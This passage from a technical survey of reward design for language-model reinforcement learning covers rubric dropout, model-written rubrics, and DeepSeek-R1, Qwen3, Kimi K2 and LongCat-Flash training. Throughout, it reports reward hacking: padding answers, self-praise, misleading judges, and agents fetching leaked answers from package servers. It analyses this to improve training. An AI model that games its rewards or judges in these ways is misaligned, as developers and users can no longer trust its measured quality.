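If a policy finds a shortcut that satisfies a criterion, a fixed rubric rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) makes the reward less predictable by randomly removing about 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each step. All 16 rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

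Suppose two responses have the same lead over the rest of the group, one because of a single criterion of weight 3 and the other because of three criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, the first response loses its lead half the time, while the second keeps at least part of its lead seven times out of eight. Training therefore reinforces broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion.

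The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policies' responses on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, two benchmarks with their own rubrics. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest policy.

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
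|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. In both fields, the ordinary run's peak score was higher than the average score late in training with dropout, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments with penalties written during training, by contrast, the late average was higher than the ordinary run's peak. But dropout takes much less compute because it needs no extra calls to a judge, and it gives developers more time to notice a decline.

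Removing 60% of the criteria in the medical runs gave a slightly lower late score than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts gave an even lower one, 27.0. The researchers suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Repeated criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains seven times out of eight. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together brought further gains in both fields and at every model size. However, the experiment had only one run per condition and measured quality only with rubrics. It therefore shows that dropout limits wrongly credited criteria, but provides little evidence about faults that no criterion mentions.

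### Rubrics written by models

Experts can't write a separate rubric for every prompt in a large training set, so developers usually have a language model do it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tested these rubrics on 169 tasks where an honest response has to explain why the supplied evidence can't support the answer the user demands.

One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no prevention trials, so it doesn't support any number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric in which one criterion gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. A response with that answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

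Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote a response designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the response, and Opus 5 checked it against a prepared statement of what the evidence supported. A rubric failed if a dishonest response scored at least as high as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

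The researchers then tested remedies on 45 especially difficult tasks. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, although the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance. Rubrics based on the prepared statements never failed, so a rubric could capture the right standard when its writer knew where the difficulty was.

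Every task was chosen to have no supported answer, and the attacker could read the rubric, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary chat. They also depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. For one set of 45 rubrics and responses, the failure rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same kind of attack to improve rubrics before training. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric, and the revision counts only if the flawed response now loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the first rubric checked only that the response named Paris as the capital of France, so a response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The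 revised rubric also checks the location.

Across nine sets of preference pairs, rubrics from this method identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the method in *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Policies trained with the new rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods. But the repairs cover only the flaws that the attacking model thinks of and the judge recognises, so they could miss a different error, such as the wrong population for Paris.

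### Whether rubrics reduce reward hacking or move it

The study by Mahmoud and colleagues shows both what rubrics can fix and what they miss. Replacing the weak judge sharply reduced the credit given for criteria that responses had not met. The policy trained with the better judge then gained reward largely by adding content that the rubrics listed, while its responses became less accurate and concise, qualities the rubrics hardly covered. It remains unclear whether this policy hacked the reward less than one trained on a reward model would have, because Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two approaches directly using DPO, not a long run of reinforcement learning.

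A broad criterion can cover some of what the specific ones omit, as the extra item about directness and tone did in the checklist study. However, a criterion such as "the response contains nothing misleading" leaves the judge to decide what counts as misleading, and the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes as it can with an ordinary judge. *Chasing the Tail* points to another option, used in Kimi K2 (discussed later), where the judge weighs the criteria itself instead of using fixed weights, but this also gives the judge more freedom.

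Narrow criteria about faults are easier to check, but someone has to discover the faults first. Baldo and colleagues look for them in the policy's responses during training, though some gaps in a rubric can be found before training. Counting the criteria in the medical and science rubrics would have shown that less than a tenth of the weight depended on claims being true or faults being absent.

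## DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards only in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek limited how long R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, trained on a learned reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training method in *DeepSeek-R1*, whose revised version appeared in *Nature*.

### Why reasoning tasks had no reward model

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. Its rewards were rule-based. An accuracy reward checked whether maths answers matched the correct ones and whether code passed test cases. A format reward, given equal weight, checked whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

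Guo and colleagues give two reasons for keeping neural reward models out of this training. They had observed that policies hack such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The length of the run makes the first reason plausible. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses, roughly 50 times as many as in each of Baldo and colleagues' runs. Its responses also became much longer and began to include checks of their own working, so a reward model might soon have had to score text unlike its training data. But the paper shows no run in which a reward model scored maths problems, so readers can't check the observation.

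Relying on programs has drawbacks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Policies can also exploit programs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a much later model, describes agents that frequently attempted reward hacking, in some cases by getting leaked answers from servers that host software packages.

DeepSeek did use a model to judge some reasoning when it selected examples for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, compared responses with a reference answer, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. This is a safer use of a judge because the judge is given the answer and the policy isn't trained against its output.

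### The reward model for helpfulness

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly on chat benchmarks. R1 therefore went through four stages: supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Reward models supplied part of the reward only in the last stage.

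One reward model scored helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 labelled that model's training data by comparing two responses to each prompt, and the final dataset contained 66,000 pairs. Guo and colleagues took several precautions against known errors.

| Precaution | Error it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 judges each pair four times, and the scores are averaged | Random variation between verdicts |
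| The order of the two responses is random each time | A preference for whichever response comes first or second |
| A pair stays only if the average score difference exceeds 1 | Unreliable labels on close calls |
| Preferred and rejected responses have comparable lengths across the dataset | Length bias |
| The reward model scores only the final answer | Interference with the reasoning that precedes it |

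The first three precautions work together. Suppose "slightly better" counts as 1 point and "significantly better" as 2 (the paper doesn't give the scale). If the judge always rates the first of two equally good responses slightly better, its four verdicts average zero when each order is used twice. Random ordering doesn't guarantee that balance, and all four verdicts will use the same order for one pair in eight. The average is then 1, which still isn't enough to keep the pair. A stronger bias could cause the pair to be kept, and using each order exactly twice would have cancelled that bias.

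Repeated judging can't remove a preference that the judge has every time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons as 79.8%, or 82.6% with a majority vote of six judgements. Voting therefore corrected only about one-seventh of the errors, and a reward model trained on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts can learn the rest.

Dropping close pairs makes the labels cleaner, but GRPO often produces such pairs because it compares responses from the same policy. The length matching also has a gap: the reward model was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, but DeepSeek set no limit on the length of the responses the model later scored. Longer responses could be outside its training distribution, as they were for the story reward model in Baldo and colleagues' experiment.

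When the helpfulness reward is based only on the final answer, a policy can't increase it just by making its reasoning look impressive. Training still changes the reasoning, though, and can reinforce stock phrases in it, as it did with the story policy's mentions of r/WritingPrompts.

### A separate model for safety

The second reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores each response separately, which suits safety because the standard is absolute. If two responses both explain how to make a weapon, a preference label can record which is better but not that both are unacceptable. The model's input also includes the reasoning, since harmful instructions could appear there even when the final answer omits them.

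Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset and gets only the corresponding reward. A needless refusal to a safety prompt therefore isn't penalized for being unhelpful, which could teach the policy to refuse too often. DeepSeek's own tests don't suggest that this happened. On 1,120 questions about risky subjects, R1 without an external filter refused 5.6% of the time, compared with 8.1% for DeepSeek-V3, and gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

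### The formula and the schedule

Guo and colleagues write the reward for the second reinforcement learning stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

reasoning reward = accuracy + format

general reward = reward-model score + format

Only one of the first two terms applies to each prompt. A maths problem gets the reasoning reward and a request for a poem gets the general reward, so the reward model never scores maths answers. The language reward applies to both and is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

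The language reward can change which response scores higher. If two poems have reward-model scores of 1.2 and 1.0, but 30% of the reasoning behind the first is in the wrong language, the language reward adds 0.7 to the first and 1.0 to the second. The totals are then 1.9 and 2.0, excluding the format reward, which is the same for both. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language, left maths performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

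The stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the policy trained only on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek added general prompts and the two reward models for the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

This limit mattered because the KL penalty was very weak. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the first reinforcement learning stage, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. With that coefficient, a response 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model incurs a penalty of only 0.01. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in the first stage. If it did the same in the second, each replacement removed the penalty on earlier drift.

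Some runs shorter than R1's last 400 steps still went wrong. At 512 responses per step, 400 steps produce about 205,000 responses, twice as many as in Baldo and colleagues' runs, where the counselling scores peaked early. However, some of R1's responses in these steps were to reasoning prompts, and the DeepSeek-R1 paper doesn't give the proportion. It also doesn't compare 200, 400 and 800 steps, so there is little reason to use 400 steps with another policy or reward model.

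Using the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps keeps exposure to them short. It also avoids following them with 1,300 steps of maths and code, which might have undone some of the improvement in chat. However, no later training stage can correct bad behaviour learned in the final steps.

### What the reward-hacking plot shows

The evidence for the limit is a plot in the paper's supplement. As the policy trains with the helpfulness reward model, its reward rises while its performance on competitive programming problems from Codeforces falls. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model.

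The plot shows that training on this reward can damage another skill. That is a serious problem for a model promoted mainly for its reasoning, and a developer who watched only the reward would have missed it. But Codeforces doesn't measure the quality of chat responses, which could have been improving while the policy lost programming skill through lack of practice or learned to reason more briefly. Even a perfect measure of helpfulness in chat might have this effect, since it wouldn't reward programming skill.

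The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the reward model is at fault, DeepSeek needs a better one or a shorter run. If the policy is forgetting, mixing in enough programming problems might be enough. DeepSeek could have tested this by having people compare chat responses from several points in the run, or by repeating the run with more programming problems. The supplement reports neither test and doesn't describe the mix of prompts behind the plot.

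Training on chat doesn't always damage reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama policy kept its maths score after training only on chat prompts, though it had much less reasoning skill to lose than R1.

### What the final stage gained

DeepSeek tested the model after each of the four stages. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure chat quality, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Stage just completed | Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Codeforces rating |
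|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervised fine-tuning | None | 50.1 | 77.0 | 1534 |
| First reinforcement learning | Programs | 55.8 | 73.2 | 1687 |
| Second supervised fine-tuning | None | 62.1 | 75.6 | 1746 |
| Second reinforcement learning | Programs, with reward models in the last 400 steps | 87.6 | 92.3 | 2029 |

The last stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. The first reinforcement learning stage, which used no reward models, raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. The preference rewards therefore probably produced most of the last stage's gains, although they were in use for less than a quarter of it.

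The Codeforces rating also rose over the last stage, to 2029. The table can't show whether the last 400 steps did any damage, because the paper gives no score from the point where the reward models were introduced. The rating might have climbed above 2029 during the first 1,300 steps of reasoning training and then dropped.

Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may come from fitting the test's criteria. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using the Arena-Hard prompt format, in which the judge writes its own answer first and then weighs helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and, where needed, creativity. The reward model learned what a judge prefers under those instructions, and the policy was then trained to score well on that reward model. This can't easily explain the larger gain on AlpacaEval, which has its own format, but the same model judged both benchmarks. The Llama policies in the Meta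 and Yale study earned high scores on a later version of Arena-Hard partly by misleading its judge.

DeepSeek gave the judge only R1's final answers, to limit length bias. It also cites human votes from Chatbot Arena, where R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model on 24 January 2025, a week after R1's release. The ranking adjusts for style, including length and formatting. This result is good evidence that R1's chat responses hadn't collapsed, but nobody voted on the model from before the last stage, so the votes don't show how much the preference rewards helped. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena's users tend to prefer agreement, even with some invalid moral claims.

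Guo and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing as an open problem, because a policy can find shortcuts in any reward that comes from a model. For these tasks, R1 relied on supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### How DeepSeek rewards general tasks now

DeepSeek later stopped waiting until the last steps of training to use reward models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and general chat and runs for thousands of steps. Programs still score reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a generative reward model scores responses against a rubric written for each prompt.

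DeepSeek merged the stages to balance different skills and avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Forgetting may also explain the Codeforces decline. Continued training on programming would counter forgetting, but it wouldn't stop the policy from exploiting gaps in the rubrics on chat prompts.

The report's formula for the advantage also drops R1's division by the standard deviation and only subtracts the group's average reward. Near-ties between chat responses therefore no longer count as much as clear wins. The report adds that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and that maths can do better with a weak penalty or none.

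*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops reward models that output a single number. Instead, the policy judges responses against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging and writing together. The company says this makes the scores highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations. But the judge and the policy are especially likely to share errors, because a model that misses a mistake when writing may also miss it when judging.

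V4 also replaces the mixed stage with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards suited to its field. The final model then writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on that text. The chat and programming specialists train separately, so a chat reward can no longer damage the programming specialist. However, if the chat specialist has learned to pad its answers, the final model will learn to pad too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, published in September 2026, keeps this overall recipe and attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and training environments.

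## Kimi K2 and Qwen3: a different reward for each kind of task

In the last 400 steps of R1's training, programs scored the maths problems and reward models scored the general prompts. In 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, two other Chinese companies, also built the general training of their models Qwen3 and Kimi K2 on choosing the reward by type of prompt. Kimi K2 judges its own responses when no answer can be checked.

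### How routing works within one run

Suppose a batch contains the problem 17 × 24 and a request for an essay about city parks, and the policy writes four responses to each.

| Prompt | Source of the score | Rewards | Advantages (reward minus mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 | A program | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Essay | A reward model | 11, 12, 13, 16 | −2, −1, 0, +3 |

An advantage compares responses to the same prompt, so an essay is never compared with an answer to a sum. But both groups update the same weights, and the essays' advantages are on average three times as large here, so they have more influence on the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation would even out the advantages, but it would also magnify small differences between responses with nearly equal rewards. Developers can also rescale the rewards or change the proportion of each kind of prompt.

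With routing, the reward model doesn't score the maths answers, so a wrong answer can't earn points by sounding confident. The reward model still scores the essays, so the policy can exploit it there, and a habit learned on essays can appear in other tasks, as ChatGPT's goblins did.

### Qwen3's three rewards

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of training for the two largest models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters. Alibaba first fine-tuned them on worked examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third stage was more supervised fine-tuning, which added a mode where the models answer without reasoning first. The last stage, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The tasks included following instructions, keeping to a format,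 open-ended chat, using tools and answering from retrieved documents.

| Reward | How it works | Alibaba's reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A program checks the response | Well-designed rules are precise and prevent reward hacking |
| Model with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against a reference answer | It accepts correct answers that a rigid program would reject |
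| Model without a reference answer | A reward model trained on human preferences gives a score | It can handle more kinds of prompt and makes the model more engaging and helpful |

The claim about rules depends heavily on the rules being "well-designed". In Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, the much smaller Qwen3-4B learned to exploit a rule-based reward.

The reference answer deals with the opposite problem, a program that is too strict. If the answer key has "15:15" and the policy writes "a quarter past three", a simple text match gives no credit, but a language model can recognise that they mean the same thing. Judging is also easier here than in Wang's experiments with school maths, where the judges did not have the correct answers. But this only works when good responses resemble each other. A reference essay about city parks would be a poor standard for judging an equally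 good essay that makes a different argument.

The reward model therefore still scores responses to most open-ended prompts, and it has the weaknesses described in earlier sections. Training it to reward engagement is risky, as Meta's experiment with heart reactions showed.

### What general training gained and what it cost

Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are some of its scores when it reasons before answering. ToolUse is Alibaba's own test, so outsiders can't check it.

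| Benchmark | After reasoning training | After adding the second mode | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in several languages) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

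Qwen3's last training stage raised its chat score by 4.4 points and its IFEval score by 6.6. The IFEval gain is better evidence for using a different reward for each kind of task, because a program scores IFEval. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained with a reward model alone, IFEval scores mostly fell. Qwen3's score rose in a run that included chat training but used rule-based rewards for instruction tasks. The two studies used different models and data, so the contrast is suggestive but doesn't prove that the rules made the difference.

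Maths and code scores got slightly worse. Most of the drop on AIME came from the supervised stage, before the last stage, general reinforcement learning, began. The score fell another 0.5 points in the last stage, which is about ten of the 1,920 attempts behind each score and could easily be chance. LiveCodeBench fell more, by 1.5 points in the last stage and 2.7 in total. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning, the last stage raised its AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and left its code score almost unchanged.

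Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and says it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. Because all three kinds of reward were in use at once, the scores don't show whether the wider training or a fault in the reward model caused the loss. Alibaba's account of the stage also omits its length and the proportion of prompts that each reward scored. Repeating the stage without the open-ended prompts would show how much of the gain in chat and the loss in code came from the reward model.

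Alibaba trained the six smaller Qwen3 models without the four stages, first to reproduce the large models' responses and then to match their token probabilities. This took about a tenth of the computing time but, as with DeepSeek-V4's distillation, it can pass on flaws from the models being copied.

### Kimi K2 ranks its own responses

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Its reinforcement learning stage trained it on all its tasks jointly. Programs check maths answers, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and code. For complex instructions, a program checks requirements such as length, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. A further check is for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

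Bai and colleagues call all of these "verifiable rewards", but the term is broader than "rule-based" because it also covers two rewards that come entirely from models. One comes from a judge trained to find factual claims that the context doesn't support, and the other from a model that checks whether an attack has produced an unsafe response.

For creative writing and open questions, K2 acts as its own critic. The process runs as follows:

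1. During supervised fine-tuning, K2 learns to judge responses from public and in-house preference datasets.
2. During reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a general prompt.
3. The critic compares the responses in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the reward for updating the policy.
5. The policy's attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards provide new training data for the critic, which then ranks the next responses.

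Kimi K2's critic compares responses using three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. The prescriptive rubrics prohibit specific habits. Moonshot's data team writes the third set for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own judgement. This helps when two criteria conflict, but makes it harder to tell why one response beat another.

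A ranking also discards the size of each difference, so if the reward depends only on rank, near-ties count as much as clear wins.

K2's training algorithm minimises this quantity for each response:

(reward − group mean − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

The old probability comes from the previous policy, which wrote the response. If the reward is 0.5 above the mean and τ is 0.5 (an invented value), the update pushes the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability towards 1, which would make the response about 2.7 times as likely. A larger τ makes the change smaller. The τ term limits each step, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can drift over many steps. A penalty with a fixed reference model would.

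Other measures limit the damage from drift. Moonshot mixes in supervised training on hand-picked examples so that the policy doesn't forget them. It also sets a maximum length for each type of task and penalises responses that exceed that length, so the policy can still gain from padding its answers, but only up to the limit.

### Rules against praise and self-justification

The prescriptive rubrics contain two rules. A response must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is good or how it meets the request.

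Moonshot introduced these rules to eliminate reward hacking. Self-praise, for example, spread in the experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues and in *Writing-Zero*. Such habits can impress a judge without improving the answer, and they are easy to recognise.

Sycophancy without compliments is harder to prohibit. A reply that soberly endorses a user's poor business plan breaks neither rule. One of the core rubrics discourages flattery anywhere in the response, but a reply can agree with a false claim without flattering anyone.

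Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may favour confident responses even to ambiguous or subjective questions, because the critic penalises disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and rewards a single, direct answer when the user asks for a recommendation. K2's answers may therefore sometimes sound more certain than they should.

For example, a user might ask which of two job offers to take without mentioning salary or location. One response picks one, and another says the choice depends on those details. The second response is more honest about what the model knows, but the rubrics could favour the first.

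This side effect would be easy to miss in testing. K2 does well on benchmarks that check whether its claims match supplied documents (it scores 88.5 on FACTS Grounding), but these benchmarks don't measure whether it sounds appropriately unsure when the evidence is incomplete. Measuring that would require questions with known levels of uncertainty and a comparison between K2's stated confidence and how often it is right.

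### Whether checkable tasks make a better judge of essays

The central claim for K2's method is that training the critic on tasks with verifiable rewards also improves its judgement of responses that nobody can check. If K2 gets a maths problem right in one attempt and wrong in another, the answer check shows which attempt the critic should have preferred. The critic could learn from many such cases to follow an argument step by step and to distrust confident conclusions that have no support.

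Those skills should help it judge a factual essay or practical advice. It is less clear how they would help it decide which of two poems is more moving, or which reply would better comfort a grieving person. A model that is better at one kind of judgement isn't always better at the other. DeepSeek's reasoning judge, for example, beat an ordinary reward model overall but did worse at judging checkable answers.

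Frequent updates also keep the critic's training data close to the policy's current outputs. Wolf and colleagues did something similar by collecting new gold labels in each round, but their labels covered the same kind of prompt that they trained the policy on. K2's critic gets new labels only on tasks with verifiable rewards. If the policy learns to write bad essays that the critic rates highly, those labels won't reveal the problem.

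The evidence in *Kimi K2* comes from the finished model. On Arena-Hard v2, K2 scored 85.0% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.8%) and DeepSeek-V3-0324 (59.3%). Bai and colleagues call its 54.5% on hard prompts state of the art, although Claude Opus 4 scored 59.7% in their table. Arena-Hard is weak evidence on this question, because in the Meta and Yale study, Llama policies that had learned to mislead judges scored higher than K2 for creative writing.

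Human votes are more convincing evidence. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard and first among models with public weights, based on more than 3,000 votes. People evidently liked its responses, but the reason could be its initial training, the hand-picked examples, the rubrics or the critic's updates.

To isolate the effect of updating the critic, Moonshot could train K2 twice from the same starting point, freezing the critic after supervised fine-tuning in one run and updating it in the other. People would then compare essays from the two policies without knowing which was which. A test that needs less compute would measure how often saved copies of the critic from different points in training agreed with human readers on the same pairs of essays. Rising agreement would support the claim, unless the critic shares its weights with the policy, in which case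 training on the essays could also explain the rise.

Bai and colleagues report neither comparison in their account of the method or their results for general tasks. The claim is plausible, especially for factual writing, but the published results don't show that updating the critic improved its judgement of open-ended responses.

### Later models from the same companies

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that handles both text and images. Moonshot now groups reinforcement learning tasks by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning or coding, regardless of whether the prompt contains an image. It also uses a generative reward model across both kinds of input.

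Training on visual tasks with checkable outcomes raised K2.5's scores on text-only tests, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond (science). Training on one kind of task can therefore help with another, whereas Qwen3 got slightly worse at maths and code. But these tests also have definite answers, so the gains don't show that what a critic learns carries over to essays.

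K2.5 can also divide a job among several copies of itself. Moonshot rewards the coordinating agent for starting these subagents, because it otherwise tends to do everything alone. With only that reward, the agent could score well by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot treats as reward hacking. Moonshot therefore adds a second reward for subagents finishing their assigned tasks. The agent might still hand out trivial tasks, but both rewards shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

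*Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose reinforcement learning again includes general tasks. Baldo and colleagues used Qwen3.5, Alibaba's successor to Qwen3, as the policy in their experiments.

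## LongCat-Flash: several rewards on the same response

The reward used to train Qwen3 and Kimi K2 mostly depended on the type of prompt. But a user may want an answer that is correct, clear and brief, and a developer who rewards all three has to combine several scores for the same response into one number.

In this example with invented numbers, a policy writes four responses to a maths question. A program checks whether each answer is correct, and a reward model scores each response as a whole.

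| Response | Correctness | Reward-model score | Raw sum | Standardised sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.66 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | +0.37 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.66 | 0 |

Adding the raw scores puts both wrong responses ahead of both correct ones, because the reward-model scores range over 8 points and correctness over 1. Standardising applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately before adding them, which gives the two rewards equal influence. Response 2, which is correct and has a higher reward-model score than response 1, now has the highest total. But response 3, which is wrong, still ranks above response 1, which is correct.

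Doubling the weight of correctness would put both correct responses ahead in this group, but the weight needed varies between groups. A balance that worked can also stop working when the rewards are changed later, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

The last column uses a gate, which rescales the reward-model scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them only if the answer is correct. A wrong response therefore can't outscore a correct one, however highly the reward model scores it. The policy can still exploit the reward model's errors, but only among correct responses.

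With a gate, a good reward-model score can also no longer partly make up for the program's mistakes, such as those caused by an answer check that is too strict. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also describes overly strict answer checks.

### What Meituan rewards

LongCat-Flash is a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan trained it on four kinds of task at once, with two or three rewards for every response. RDPO is the paper's method for combining the rewards.

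| Task | Rewards for each response |
|---|---|
| Maths | Correct answer, length |
| Code | Working program, length |
| Instruction following | Rule-based check of the constraints, rubric |
| General writing | Rubric, reward model, length |

The rubric reward is the usual weighted share of criteria met, but it drops to zero if the response fails any criterion marked essential. The length reward is 1 for responses no longer than the average length of the starting model's successful responses to the same prompt, and falls increasingly fast beyond that length.

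Meituan also uses gates, where one reward limits another. If a story's rubric reward is below 0.5, its reward-model score can't exceed its rubric reward. A similar rule limits the length reward, so a policy can't get much reward by writing a short wrong answer.

These gates are softer than the one in the example. A story that misses the threshold with a rubric reward of 0.45 but has a reward-model score of 0.9 keeps half of that score, for a total of 0.90. A story that passes with a rubric reward of 0.55 but has a reward-model score of only 0.1 totals 0.65, so it ranks below the first. A story that fails an essential criterion gets zero from both rewards, so the gate is strict only for criteria the rubric's writer has marked as essential.

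### Putting the rewards on one scale

If a developer adds raw rewards, each one's influence is proportional to its standard deviation within the group. In the maths example, the standard deviations are 2.9 for the reward model and 0.5 for correctness, so the reward model has almost six times as much influence. Dividing the total by its standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, doesn't change this ratio.

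Meituan rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, but a shared range doesn't guarantee equal influence. If half the stories get a rubric reward of 1 and half get 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. If their reward-model scores all lie between 0.6 and 0.7, the standard deviation is at most 0.05, so the reward model has little influence. Standardising both rewards would increase its influence relative to the rubric by at least ten times. That would help only if the small differences in its scores reflect quality rather than error.

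An earlier method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them. Bai and colleagues object that one response can then dominate the update. If only one response in a group of eight passes a check, standardising gives it +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so the passing response accounts for half of the total absolute value of the advantages.

RDPO replaces this step with what Meituan calls magnitude-aware quantile normalisation. It sorts the scores and shrinks the gap between each pair of neighbours:

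gap = log(1 + difference / scale)

The scale depends on how widely that reward varies across the whole batch. The method then spaces the responses in proportion to the shrunken gaps and converts their positions into values from a normal distribution. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 13 and the scale is 1, the last gap makes up 83% of the range before shrinking and 63% after, so the outlier counts for less.

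This is sensible for an outlying reward-model score, which may well be an error. It's less clearly sensible when only one response solves a hard problem, because a developer may want that response to dominate. Like ordinary standardising, the method also magnifies small gaps between nearly tied scores, because it uses only each gap's share of the total.

### When two rewards measure the same thing

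Rewards for the same response often overlap. A judge with a rubric and a reward model may both favour a well-organised story, so adding their scores counts good organisation twice. Rewards can also conflict. If longer stories get higher reward-model scores, the reward model and the length reward partly cancel out.

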